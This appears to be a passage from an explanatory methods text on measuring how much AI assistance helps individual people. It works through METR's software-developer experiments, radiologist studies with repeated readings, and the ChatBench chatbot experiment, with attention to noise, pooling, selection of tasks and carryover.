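In the bail trial, one judge decided some cases with the risk score and others without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applied the same design to 16 software developers and randomly chose which of each developer's tasks could involve AI. Because every developer worked under both conditions, the results include an estimate of each developer's average gain or loss, which the inventory and writing experiments could not provide. These estimates are very rough, and a larger follow-up had a different problem because developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

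### The 2025 experiment

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited developers with an average of five years' experience on large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours each on average. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

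Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. This result is now dated, since it covers the tools of February to June 2025. The developers also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant.

A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks that chance assigned to AI also looked longer from the start. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. The researchers therefore compared tasks with similar forecasts, using the formula:

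log(time) = *a* + *b* × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + *d* × log(forecast without AI) + chance variation

Using logarithms turns *b* into a percentage change, so an extra 10% counts the same on a short task as on a long one. Here *b* was about 0.17, which means tasks took 1.19 times as long. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so adjusting for them does not bias the comparison.

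### One person under both conditions

Each task still has only one observed completion time, either with AI or without it, but random assignment splits each developer's tasks into two comparable groups. The difference between the groups' average times therefore estimates the average effect of AI for that developer. With enough tasks, the experiment would identify this effect exactly, without any assumptions about how developers resemble one another.

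Even data on unlimited tasks would not identify the share of a developer's tasks that AI speeds up. The limits for between-person experiments apply here too, because each task, like each person in those experiments, is observed under only one condition. Becker and colleagues found that nearly every percentile of completion time was longer with AI, but a task could fall at a different percentile with AI than without it, so this does not show that AI slowed nearly every task.

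The comparison also requires that tasks do not affect one another. One developer's assistant found a testing function in the project that the developer had not known about. Knowing about it could speed up later tasks done without AI, which would be carryover. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved the tasks without AI for when they felt fresh. None reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

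### What fifteen tasks can show

The 246 tasks average about 15 per developer, or seven or eight in each condition. The precision of an estimate from so few tasks depends on how much completion times vary for reasons other than AI. The published confidence interval implies that the logarithm of completion time had a standard deviation of about 0.62 among tasks with the same forecast. A task that would usually take two hours would then take between 1.1 and 3.7 hours about two thirds of the time.

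With *n*₁ tasks with AI and *n*₀ without, the standard error of one developer's effect is:

standard error = 0.62 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀)

For a developer who does eight tasks with AI and seven without, the standard error is 0.32. If such a developer's tasks seemed to take 19% longer with AI, the 95% confidence interval would run from 37% less time to 123% more. The actual numbers of tasks ranged from one in each condition for one developer to 15 and 13 for another. Even for the developer with 28 tasks, the standard error is about 0.23, so the interval around an estimated effect of zero would run from 37% less time to 58% more.

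Measuring AI's effect on one developer to within about 10% would take some 600 tasks. At two hours each, that is around seven months of full-time work, and the developer would probably be using a different model by the end.

Becker and colleagues write that 75% of the developers experienced slowdown, meaning that 12 of the 16 individual estimates showed a slowdown. But if AI had slowed everyone by exactly 19%, chance would still have given about five developers an estimated speedup, leaving 11 with an estimated slowdown. With 15 tasks per developer, the 16 estimates would typically have ranged from about 32% less time with AI to 110% more. The count of 12 is therefore no evidence that the effect differed between developers, though it may have.

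### The follow-up and partial pooling

METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI allowed, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Neither result rules out a slowdown, and METR (2026) considers both unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

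With about 14 tasks per developer, the second experiment has the same trouble measuring individuals as the first. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a teaching exercise based on the first experiment's data, suggests a hierarchical model, which estimates all the developers' effects together instead of one at a time. Such a model uses partial pooling, which pulls each developer's estimate toward the group average, and pulls hardest on the noisiest estimates. In its simplest form:

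pooled estimate = group average + *w* × (own estimate − group average)

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + standard error²)

Here *τ* (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across developers, which the model estimates from the data. If developers hardly differ, *τ* is small and almost everyone's estimate is close to the group average. If they differ a lot, or if each has done many tasks, *w* is close to 1 and the estimates barely change.

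Suppose that AI reduces task times by 7% on average, that *τ* is 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, and that one developer's own tasks show a 50% reduction. The pooled estimate depends on how many tasks lie behind that figure:

| Number of tasks, half with AI | Standard error | Weight on own estimate, *w* | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 9% | 12% less time |
| 16 | 0.31 | 29% | 22% less time |
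| 60 | 0.16 | 61% | 36% less time |

Partial pooling is especially useful for the developer with the largest estimated benefit, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large, like the largest gap between two samples in the inventory game. Pooling corrects for this if the model describes the differences between developers reasonably well.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) fitted a hierarchical model to the follow-up's data. The model's average estimate was a 7% reduction in time, compared with 6% from a simple analysis of all the tasks. The largest pooled estimate for any one developer was a 25% reduction.

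That 25% is the model's best estimate of one developer's average effect on the sort of tasks that this developer submitted. It depends partly on the other developers' results, which pulled it toward 7%. TFD gives no margin of error, but a rough one is possible. The follow-up's confidence intervals imply that task times varied even more than in the first experiment, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. If *τ* is 0.2, the largest pooled estimate among 57 developers should be around 23%, close to the one that TFD found. On those assumptions, the 95% interval for this developer runs from 47% less time to 7% more. AI probably makes this person faster, but the data don't show whether by a little or by almost half, or whether another developer gains more. The figure also doesn't apply to any single task, or to the tasks that the developer kept out of the experiment.

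### Tasks that never entered the comparison

By late 2025, many developers were using AI agents that could work for long stretches on their own, and fewer people wanted to join an experiment that would take the agents away for half their tasks. In METR's survey of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after learning they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of those tasks. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

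A hypothetical example shows how this can affect the results. A developer has 16 tasks. Twelve are familiar fixes that each take 2 hours without AI and 2.2 hours with it. The other four are long, repetitive changes that each take 6 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Half the tasks of each kind are randomly assigned to be done with AI.

| What the developer does | Average hours without AI | Average hours with AI | Apparent change in time |
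|---|---|---|---|
| Submits and finishes every task | 3.00 | 2.15 | −28% |
| Leaves the repetitive tasks off the list | 2.00 | 2.20 | +10% |
| Submits every task, but skips repetitive ones if AI is not allowed | 2.00 | 2.15 | +7.5% |

AI saves this developer more than a quarter of the time, yet in the second and third rows it seems to cause a slowdown.

The two kinds of selection cause different problems. In the second row, the comparison is still fair, and AI does slow down the familiar fixes by 10%. The result is correct for the submitted tasks but misleading about the developer's work as a whole. In the third row, the comparison is unfair because the AI group contains repetitive tasks and the other group doesn't. Adjusting for forecasts would not fix this, since no long task done without AI remains to compare with the long tasks done with it. In both cases, the data don't show how long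 the repetitive tasks would have taken without AI. Random assignment was supposed to provide those times for a fair sample of tasks, but the developer's choices removed those tasks.

This was less of a problem in the first experiment. Developers had committed to finishing everything, and they failed to complete seven tasks without AI and six with it. Among the developers who completed all their tasks, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall figure. Developers also intentionally dropped 24 other tasks, most often because the work proved too hard, and told the researchers that the rules on AI were not the reason.

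METR believes that the follow-up probably understates how much AI helps, which is reasonable because developers were avoiding the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. But the experiment has no data on the tasks they withheld, so the size of the error can't be determined from it. Suppose that developers withheld a fifth of their tasks, and that AI reduces time by 6% on the rest. If AI would have halved the time on the withheld tasks, the average reduction over all the tasks is 17% (averaging in logarithms, as METR does). If it would have cut their time by nine tenths, for example from 20 hours to two, the average reduction is 40%.

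TFD tried a rough correction by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and that their effects were near the top of the range seen in the data. This gave a 20% reduction, which TFD makes clear is more a scenario than an estimate. The assumed half is probably too high, because the survey found that up to half of the developers withheld some tasks, not that half of the tasks were missing.

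Agents also made the outcome harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some had trouble saying how long each task had taken. Overlapping work also weakens the assumption that tasks do not influence one another, because developers use the time spent waiting on one task to work on another.

One remedy is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can withhold one, and never ask anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment published on November 30, gave participants eight hours of active work to make a program for training a language model run faster. It randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.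 But the result compares two models, so it does not show how much either helps relative to working without AI, and each participant again worked under only one condition.

### Asking developers for the missing outcome

A much easier approach is to ask people how long the work would have taken under the other condition. The 2025 experiment tested this directly, because the developers had forecast how long every task would take with AI and without it. The experiment then measured the actual time for one of those two conditions on each task.

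Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their times by 24%. After finishing, with weeks of experience using the tools, they still estimated that it had reduced them by 20%. It had actually increased them by 19%, and the developers' estimate was far outside the confidence interval for the measured effect. Outside experts, who had read a detailed description of the experiment, were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

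The developers' forecasts were still informative about which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. The developers also had some idea of where AI would be most useful. AI caused no slowdown on the tasks where they predicted the biggest savings, and the slowdown was greatest where they predicted the smallest. TFD found a similar pattern in the follow-up, with a 12% reduction on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others, though TFD picked the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the difference larger. Asking developers might therefore help someone decide which jobs to give to an AI, even though the developers' estimates of the total time saved were badly wrong.

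The test measures only how accurate the developers' guesses were on average. It can't show which developers guessed well about themselves, because 15 tasks each are too few to determine AI's true effect on one person. It was also a single test of 16 people using tools that are now out of date, so the error may be smaller today, or even in the opposite direction.

Self-reports remain common because they are easy to collect. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents were also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The two measures can differ because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building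 an unnecessary dashboard.

Some of the answers are hard to believe. Two of the questions about value should have drawn roughly the same answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people emailed took part. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the 2025 result, which may have made their estimates more accurate or just more cautious.

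## Radiologists who read scans with and without AI

A radiologist can read the same chest X-ray twice, weeks apart, once with AI and once without, whereas a programmer can fix a given bug only once. If nothing else changes between the two readings, they give both potential outcomes for that radiologist on that scan. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) collected such pairs from some of its 227 radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used data on 140 radiologists from the same project to study who benefited from AI. Repeated reading introduces its own problems, because radiologists often read the same scan differently the second time even without AI, and advice on one scan may change how they read the next.

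### Three ways to arrange the readings

The participants examined X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford. For each possible abnormality, they used a slider to report the probability that it was present. The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, gave its own probabilities without explanation. An abnormality counted as present if the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists was above 50%. A participant's error is the distance between their reported probability and that answer, so reporting 30% for an absent abnormality is an error of 0.3.

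The researchers also varied whether participants saw the patient's clinical history, which made four conditions: AI, history, both or neither. They arranged the readings in three ways:

| Participants | Scans | Order and gap |
|---|---|---|
| 159 radiologists | 60 scans read once each, 15 in each condition | Conditions in random order |
| 33 radiologists in Vietnam | The same 60 scans in all four conditions | Four sessions at least two weeks apart, with all four conditions in every session |
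| 35 radiologists | 50 scans read twice each | All scans without AI, then all of them with it |

Like METR's developers, the 159 radiologists worked under both conditions but never on the same case twice. Only the other 68 read the same scan with and without AI. The 35 who read without AI first had no AI answer to remember, but any benefit they got from looking at the scan again counts as a benefit of AI.

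### No average gain

Agarwal and colleagues first circulated their results in July 2023, and they still find no average improvement from AI in the latest version. When radiologists weren't given the patient's clinical history, their average error was 0.226 without AI and 0.003 higher with it (95% confidence interval −0.005 to +0.011). Yet the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists' answers moved toward its predictions.

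The average combines effects in opposite directions. AI assistance reduced errors when the AI gave an abnormality a very low probability, and increased them when its prediction was uncertain. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight but also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. A faint shadow that raised both the radiologist's and the AI's estimates of the probability of an abnormality could therefore be counted twice.

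Newer studies also find that wrong AI advice does harm. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on an experiment with 60 screening mammograms. When the AI gave a false negative, unassisted radiologists had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of real cases they caught) than those using it. Language models add another risk because they can explain wrong advice convincingly. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which 10 readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with a language model's advice. The researchers suggest that expertise may protect people against persuasive but incorrect reasoning.

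### What has to stay the same between readings

Comparing a radiologist's readings of the same scan with and without AI shows the effect of AI only if the radiologist has not remembered the scan, learned something or become tired between the readings. Agarwal and colleagues tested for memory by checking whether radiologists who had seen the AI's prediction for a scan in one session gave assessments closer to that prediction in the next. They found no such effect, although radiologists did move toward the prediction when it was on the screen.

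Radiologists in the Vietnamese group showed signs of improving with practice, spending about 80 seconds less on each scan in the fourth session than in the first. Their unaided error also fell by about 0.02, but this may be chance, since the paper reports no evidence that order affected accuracy. Every session included all four conditions, so practice should affect them about equally and largely cancel out of a radiologist's average difference between conditions. It doesn't cancel out when comparing a single pair of readings, because one always comes later than the other.

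Other studies control order and memory to very different degrees:

- **A long gap.** In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* (2022), twelve physicians read 230 X-rays with and without AI, four weeks apart.
- **Mixed order but no set gap.** In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists read 50 scans twice over several days, with the AI reading equally likely to come first or second.
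- **Fixed order and a short gap.** In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), the AI-assisted reading always came second, 6.3 days later on average and sometimes on the same day. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 78.3%, which was not statistically significant.
- **Fixed order and different scans.** In *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2024), 111 radiologists read 50 scans without AI and then 50 others with it. Their average score rose from 597 to 619 and their time fell by about 40%, but practice or an easier second set could have caused both changes.

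### Two readings differ even if AI does nothing

Suppose a radiologist has an 80% chance of reading each of 100 difficult scans correctly, with or without AI. The AI has no effect on this person's accuracy. If luck on one reading is unrelated to luck on the other, the results will typically be:

| | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 64 | 16 |
| Wrong without AI | 16 | 4 |

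AI seems to have helped on 16 scans and done harm on another 16, but two readings without AI would produce the same table. The radiologist's overall score is also uncertain, because with 60 scans the difference between the two accuracy rates has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Roughly one in three radiologists whose accuracy AI doesn't change would seem to gain or lose more than that.

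Researchers can measure this noise by having people read a scan again under the same condition. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* repeated 77 X-rays among new ones without telling the radiologists. If 16% of answers change from right to wrong between two unaided readings, the same percentage between an unaided reading and an assisted one is no evidence that AI caused harm. The Vietnamese radiologists read every scan twice without AI, but one of those readings included the clinical history, so differences between the two readings are not purely noise.

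Unlimited readings would show that this radiologist is right 80% of the time in each condition, so the average effect of the AI on a scan is zero. But each reading happens either with or without the AI, so the other outcome on that occasion is still missing, and the limits from the two-by-two table still apply. The AI might never change an answer, or it might spoil a correct one on up to 20% of occasions and rescue a wrong one equally often.

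Noise may also explain part of Agarwal and colleagues' finding that AI helped when radiologists' unaided answers were uncertain and did harm when they were confident that an abnormality was absent. Suppose a radiologist reading healthy scans reports a 10% chance of an abnormality half the time and 50% the other half, with or without AI. Whichever answer the radiologist gives unaided, the average error on the next reading, with AI, is 0.3. That is more than the error of 0.1 from an unaided answer of 10% and less than the error of 0.5 from an answer of 50%, so AI would seem to harm the confident readings and help the uncertain ones even though it had no effect. The finding about the AI's confidence does not have this problem, because the AI's prediction for a scan is the same at every reading.

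### How much radiologists differed

According to Agarwal and colleagues, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. Chance alone would have made about half seem to improve even if AI had affected nobody, so this figure does not show that AI helped about half of them and harmed the rest.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate real differences from chance. They measured error on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged it over 15 abnormalities, and used partial pooling to pull each radiologist's estimated effect toward the group average. To decide how strongly to pull, they calculated how much of the variation was real:

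variance of true effects = variance of estimated effects − average squared standard error

Suppose the estimated effects have a standard deviation of 1.0 points and each has a standard error of 0.8. The variance of the true effects is then 1.0 − 0.64 = 0.36, so their standard deviation is 0.6. Shrinkage moves each estimate toward the average, to 36% of its original distance.

After pooling, the effects ranged from 1.3 points worse with AI to 1.4 points better, and the middle half of radiologists spanned 0.8 points. Unaided error varied more, from 6.1 to 14.2 points, with the middle half spanning 2.0 points. The effects of AI were more spread out on the broad question of whether a scan was abnormal at all, ranging from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

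Yu and colleagues also split 136 radiologists at the median estimated effect. The two halves differed by 0.83 points, with a tiny p-value. That gap is a useful benchmark for what an ideal predictor could find, but the p-value is not evidence of real differences, because the researchers compared the halves on the same estimates they had used to split them. Splitting 136 random numbers at their median would also give a tiny p-value. The evidence for real differences therefore comes from the variance calculation.

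### Experience and skill as predictors

Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not reliably identify who would gain, either separately or together. When they used a model combining all three traits, radiologists with higher predicted gains improved by 0.07 points and those with lower predicted gains improved by 0.09. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the analysis could have missed a moderately useful predictor.

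Unaided accuracy no longer seemed to be a strong predictor of benefit from AI after the researchers corrected for regression to the mean. The effect of AI is unaided error minus assisted error, so bad luck on the unaided readings makes a radiologist look less skilled and also makes AI look more helpful. In the uncorrected analysis, each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.3 points of extra benefit.

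Suppose that AI does nothing, that radiologists' true unaided errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that chance adds a standard deviation of 1.5. The false slope would be:

1.5² / (2² + 1.5²) = 0.36

Yu and colleagues then measured the benefit of AI on one scan and the radiologist's unaided error on all the others, so that luck on a scan could no longer affect both. The relationship between benefit and unaided error was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were usually still more accurate with it.

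It is not settled which radiologists benefit from AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of their repeated readings that found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well and among less skilled radiologists. Yu and colleagues recommend testing each radiologist with and without the AI before deciding whether to provide it, but such a test would need many scans because of the noise between readings.

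### How earlier advice affects later readings

Separate scans do not remove carryover. A radiologist who has seen AI predictions all morning may have learned to notice faint signs of disease, or may have stopped looking carefully. Either would affect the afternoon's readings without AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects on a given decision that depend on what came before it:

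- **Global effect:** having had AI on every decision so far, including this one, compared with never having had it.
- **Immediate effect:** getting AI for the first time on this decision, compared with never having had it.
- **Habituation effect:** having had AI all along, compared with getting it for the first time now.
- **Skilling effect:** losing AI now after having had it until now, compared with never having had it.

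The global effect is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. The skilling effect is negative if people have come to depend on the AI and positive if they have learned from it. Here are two invented groups of radiologists, with accuracy on their hundredth scan:

| AI on earlier scans | AI on this scan | Group that learns from AI | Group that comes to depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 80% | 80% |
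| No | Yes | 84% | 84% |
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Yes | No | 86% | 70% |

In both groups, the immediate effect is 4 points, the habituation effect is 6 and the global effect is 10. The skilling effect is +6 points in the group that learns and −10 in the group that becomes dependent.

### Randomizing scans or randomizing readers

Suppose an experimenter randomly provides AI on half of each radiologist's scans, and the effect of earlier exposure is proportional to the share of scans read with AI. By the hundredth scan, everyone has had AI about half the time. Accuracy with AI is then 87% in both groups. Without AI, it is 83% in the group that learns and 75% in the group that becomes dependent, so the measured effects are 4 and 12 points. Neither matches the global effect of 10 points, because the unaided readings no longer measure how people would perform if they had never used AI.

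With a share *p* of scans read with AI, the general rule under this assumption is:

measured effect = global effect − (1 − *p*) × habituation effect − *p* × skilling effect

The worked examples in Wang and Baiocchi's paper set the skilling effect to zero, but randomizing case by case still gives the wrong global effect. In one example, people grow more willing to accept an algorithm's advice the longer they use it. If the algorithm is right 80% of the time and long exposure raises agreement with it by 10 percentage points, an experiment that provides AI on half the cases eventually understates the global effect by 3 points. If people instead learn to tell good advice from bad, so that agreement rises by 10 points when the advice is right and falls by 10 when it is wrong, the experiment understates the effect by 5 points.

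Giving some radiologists AI on every scan and others on none correctly measures the global effect. But this is again a between-person design, so it cannot estimate AI's average effect on any one radiologist. It also cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation, or show what happens when radiologists lose the AI.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some people start using AI partway through and others stop. With three periods, it has six groups:

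| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| Starts in period 2 | No AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in period 3 | No AI | No AI | AI |
| Stops after period 1 | AI | No AI | No AI |
| Stops after period 2 | AI | AI | No AI |

In period 3, subtracting the "never" group's average outcome from the "always" group's gives the global effect. The same subtraction gives the immediate effect for the group that has just started using AI, and the skilling effect for the group that has just stopped. These effects are averages over people, so the design shows how carryover works but not which radiologists it affects.

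The design also needs many participants, because each comparison uses only some of the groups. Wang and Baiocchi simulated trust that grows with exposure. When long exposure raised agreement by 10 points, the design needed more than about 830 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomizing by case did. When the rise was 20 points, it needed about 175. Their review of 274 trials found a median of 89 decision-makers, and only 51 of the trials examined whether effects changed with exposure or lasted after the AI was removed.

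In one check for carryover in the chest X-ray data, Agarwal and colleagues used only the scans that radiologists read before first changing conditions, 15 each for the group of 159 and five each for the Vietnamese group. On these scans, error was 0.011 higher with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.024 to +0.046. This is consistent with the main result, but the interval is more than four times as wide, so the check can't rule out a good deal of carryover. Every participant had also studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions during training, so even these first readings came after some exposure to the AI.

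## Answering alone first and then with a chatbot

The radiologists who read the same scans in several sessions waited at least two weeks between sessions. In the *ChatBench* experiment (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), some people answered a question alone and then again with an AI a moment later. They had no time to forget the question or improve with practice, but committing to the first answer may have affected the second. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses data from this experiment to estimate how well 667 people work alone and with AI.

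### Two answers to the same question

The experiment used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a standard test for AI models. Each person worked on one subject, answering three questions alone and then nine others with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models. The questions each person answered alone were chosen at random, so neither set was harder on average.

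For the nine chatbot questions, Chang and colleagues randomly divided people into two groups. The direct group could use the chatbot immediately. The answer-first group gave a provisional answer to each question before answering it again with the chatbot, so only this group answered the same questions with and without it. The chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to abandon 10% of their right ones.

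On the three questions that everyone answered alone, people were right about 55% of the time. If the provisional answers were equally accurate, 1,000 of them would divide like this:

| | Right with the chatbot | Wrong with the chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 495 | 55 | 550 |
| Wrong alone | 243 | 207 | 450 |
| Total | 738 | 262 | 1,000 |

The share harmed is 5.5%. If different people had supplied the two sets of answers, the totals would have shown only that this share was between 0 and 26%.

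### Does answering first change the final answer?

The table pairs each person's unaided answer with the answer they give after then consulting the chatbot. Someone who goes straight to the chatbot might answer differently. Suppose a person would correctly choose B alone, but would accept the chatbot's wrong answer, C, if they consulted it immediately. If they had already chosen B, they might stick with it, and the data from the answer-first group would then not show the harm of going straight to the chatbot.

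Chang and colleagues included the direct group because they suspected that answering first might change how people use the chatbot. Averaged over the five sets of questions (three levels of mathematics, physics and moral judgment), the groups' final accuracy was similar:

| Chatbot | Direct group | Answer-first group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 70% |

The margin of error on each difference is about five or six percentage points. Similar averages are reassuring if only the average effect matters, but they don't show that the same people would gain and lose in both groups. If answering first protects some people from bad advice and makes others reject good advice, the two changes can cancel out in the average.

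Some evidence of this comes from veterinary medicine. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions immediately, and eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. The second group changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's.

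Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% and 90%. But on findings where radiologists usually agree, those who answered first did slightly worse when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly better when it was wrong (66% against 62%). The groups were small, so these differences are uncertain. Earlier studies summarized in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) also suggest that answering first reduces experts' reliance on wrong advice but leads them to make less use of good advice.

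The provisional answers may also differ from what people would do with no chatbot available. The bonus of 10 cents per right answer covered at most 13 questions, so it allowed for only one paid answer to each. People may have had little reason to try hard the first time, knowing that they would soon get help. They had also used the chatbot by the second of the nine questions, so carryover is possible.

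Researchers therefore observe how each person in the answer-first group does alone and with a chatbot as a second opinion. They still don't observe how that person would have done by consulting the chatbot immediately.

### Tasks with many linked steps

Answering alone first is practical for a short question with one answer. With an essay or a computer program, people would have to finish the whole task alone before getting help. The AI could then only help them revise what they had made, whereas with AI from the beginning they might have chosen a different argument or design.

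Asking for a provisional answer at every step doesn't show how the work would have ended without the chatbot. Suppose a programmer has to find a fault, plan a repair and write the code. Working alone, the programmer looks in the wrong file, and the chatbot then points to the right one. The programmer next plans the repair alone, but starts from the file the chatbot identified. Without the chatbot, the programmer might have found that file an hour later or never.

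Early independent work can also change how people use AI later. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had people write an essay about the four-day working week. Some had an ordinary chatbot from the start. Others began with a chatbot set up to teach, and got the ordinary one only after stating a position and a supporting argument. This second group spent longer writing, sent more prompts, and was faster afterwards at judging AI-written passages on the same topic. Because the order of help caused these differences, an essay started alone and finished with AI does not show what the same writer would have produced with AI throughout.

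### A model with two abilities

The people in the direct group never answered the same question both ways. Riedl and Weidmann instead estimate two general abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. Their model is:

chance of being right alone = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *β*)))

chance of being right with AI = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*κ* − *β* − *γ*)))

Here *θ* (theta) is the person's ability alone and *κ* (kappa) is their ability with AI. The question's difficulty is *β* (beta) for someone working alone, and *γ* (gamma) is the change in that difficulty when people have AI. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 70% when ability is 0.85 higher.

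Each question got about five answers from people working alone and 15 from people with AI. This lets the model separate hard questions from weak answerers. Because each person answered so few questions, the model relies heavily on partial pooling.

On average, accuracy was 24 percentage points higher with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with Llama, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. These estimates depend on the statistical model. The 2025 version of the analysis, as Riedl and Weidmann summarized it, put the gains at 29 and 23 points for the same 667 people.

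Riedl and Weidmann argue that people were not simply copying the AI, because they improved even on questions that it could not solve alone. But they classified these questions using tests in which the AI had to reply with a single letter. On elementary mathematics, Llama scored 43% that way and 88% when Chang and colleagues let it write out its reasoning, as it would in a chat. So the chatbot could probably have answered many of the questions classified as unsolvable. A separate analysis that uses the written-out answers still finds some benefit from working together. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, people with AI did 4.6 points better than the more accurate of the two.

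### How much people's ranks change

Riedl and Weidmann report that the variance of ability fell by 59%, from 1.39 without AI to 0.58 with it. Gaps between people scale with the standard deviation, which fell by about 35%, from 1.18 to 0.76, so the paper overstates the change when it describes it as closing 59% of the gap between the best and worst users. Even the 35% figure is uncertain, because another analysis in the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.85 for solo ability. Part of the narrowing occurs because people who already answer most questions correctly have little room to improve.

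The writing experiment could not show how closely each person's results with and without AI were related. ChatBench can estimate this for general ability, because everyone answered some questions alone and others with AI. The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. If abilities follow a bell curve, about 40% of the people in the top quarter without AI would also be in the top quarter with it. That share would be 100% under rank preservation and 25% if the two abilities were unrelated.

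The correlation was much higher, at 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), among people for whom Riedl and Weidmann had six solo answers instead of three. About 56% of the top quarter would then keep their place. More answers measure solo ability better, which favors the higher figure. However, the people with a second round of solo answers belonged to the answer-first group. If they tended to stick with their provisional answers, that would also make their results with AI resemble their results alone. (It is unclear which six answers the paper means, since people in this group gave three answers alone and nine provisional ones.)

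Another comparison makes the change in ranks look smaller. When Riedl and Weidmann estimated solo ability separately for the two rounds, the estimates had a correlation of 0.82 (interval 0.61 to 0.98). Ranks therefore seem to change somewhat even between two rounds without AI, and 0.64 is not far below 0.82. Still, a model with two abilities predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one. AI probably does change people's ranks, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

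### The switches from right to wrong are simulated

Riedl and Weidmann used their fitted model to simulate each person's answers alone and with each chatbot, including the one that the person never used. In these simulations, people switch from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama. They switch from wrong to right on 29% with GPT-4o and 25% with Llama.

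In the model's equations, only ability and difficulty connect a person's two answers. For a given ability and difficulty, someone who is right alone is no more likely to be right with AI than someone who is wrong alone. The paper does not state how the simulated answers were drawn, but if they were drawn from these equations, they are independent in this sense.

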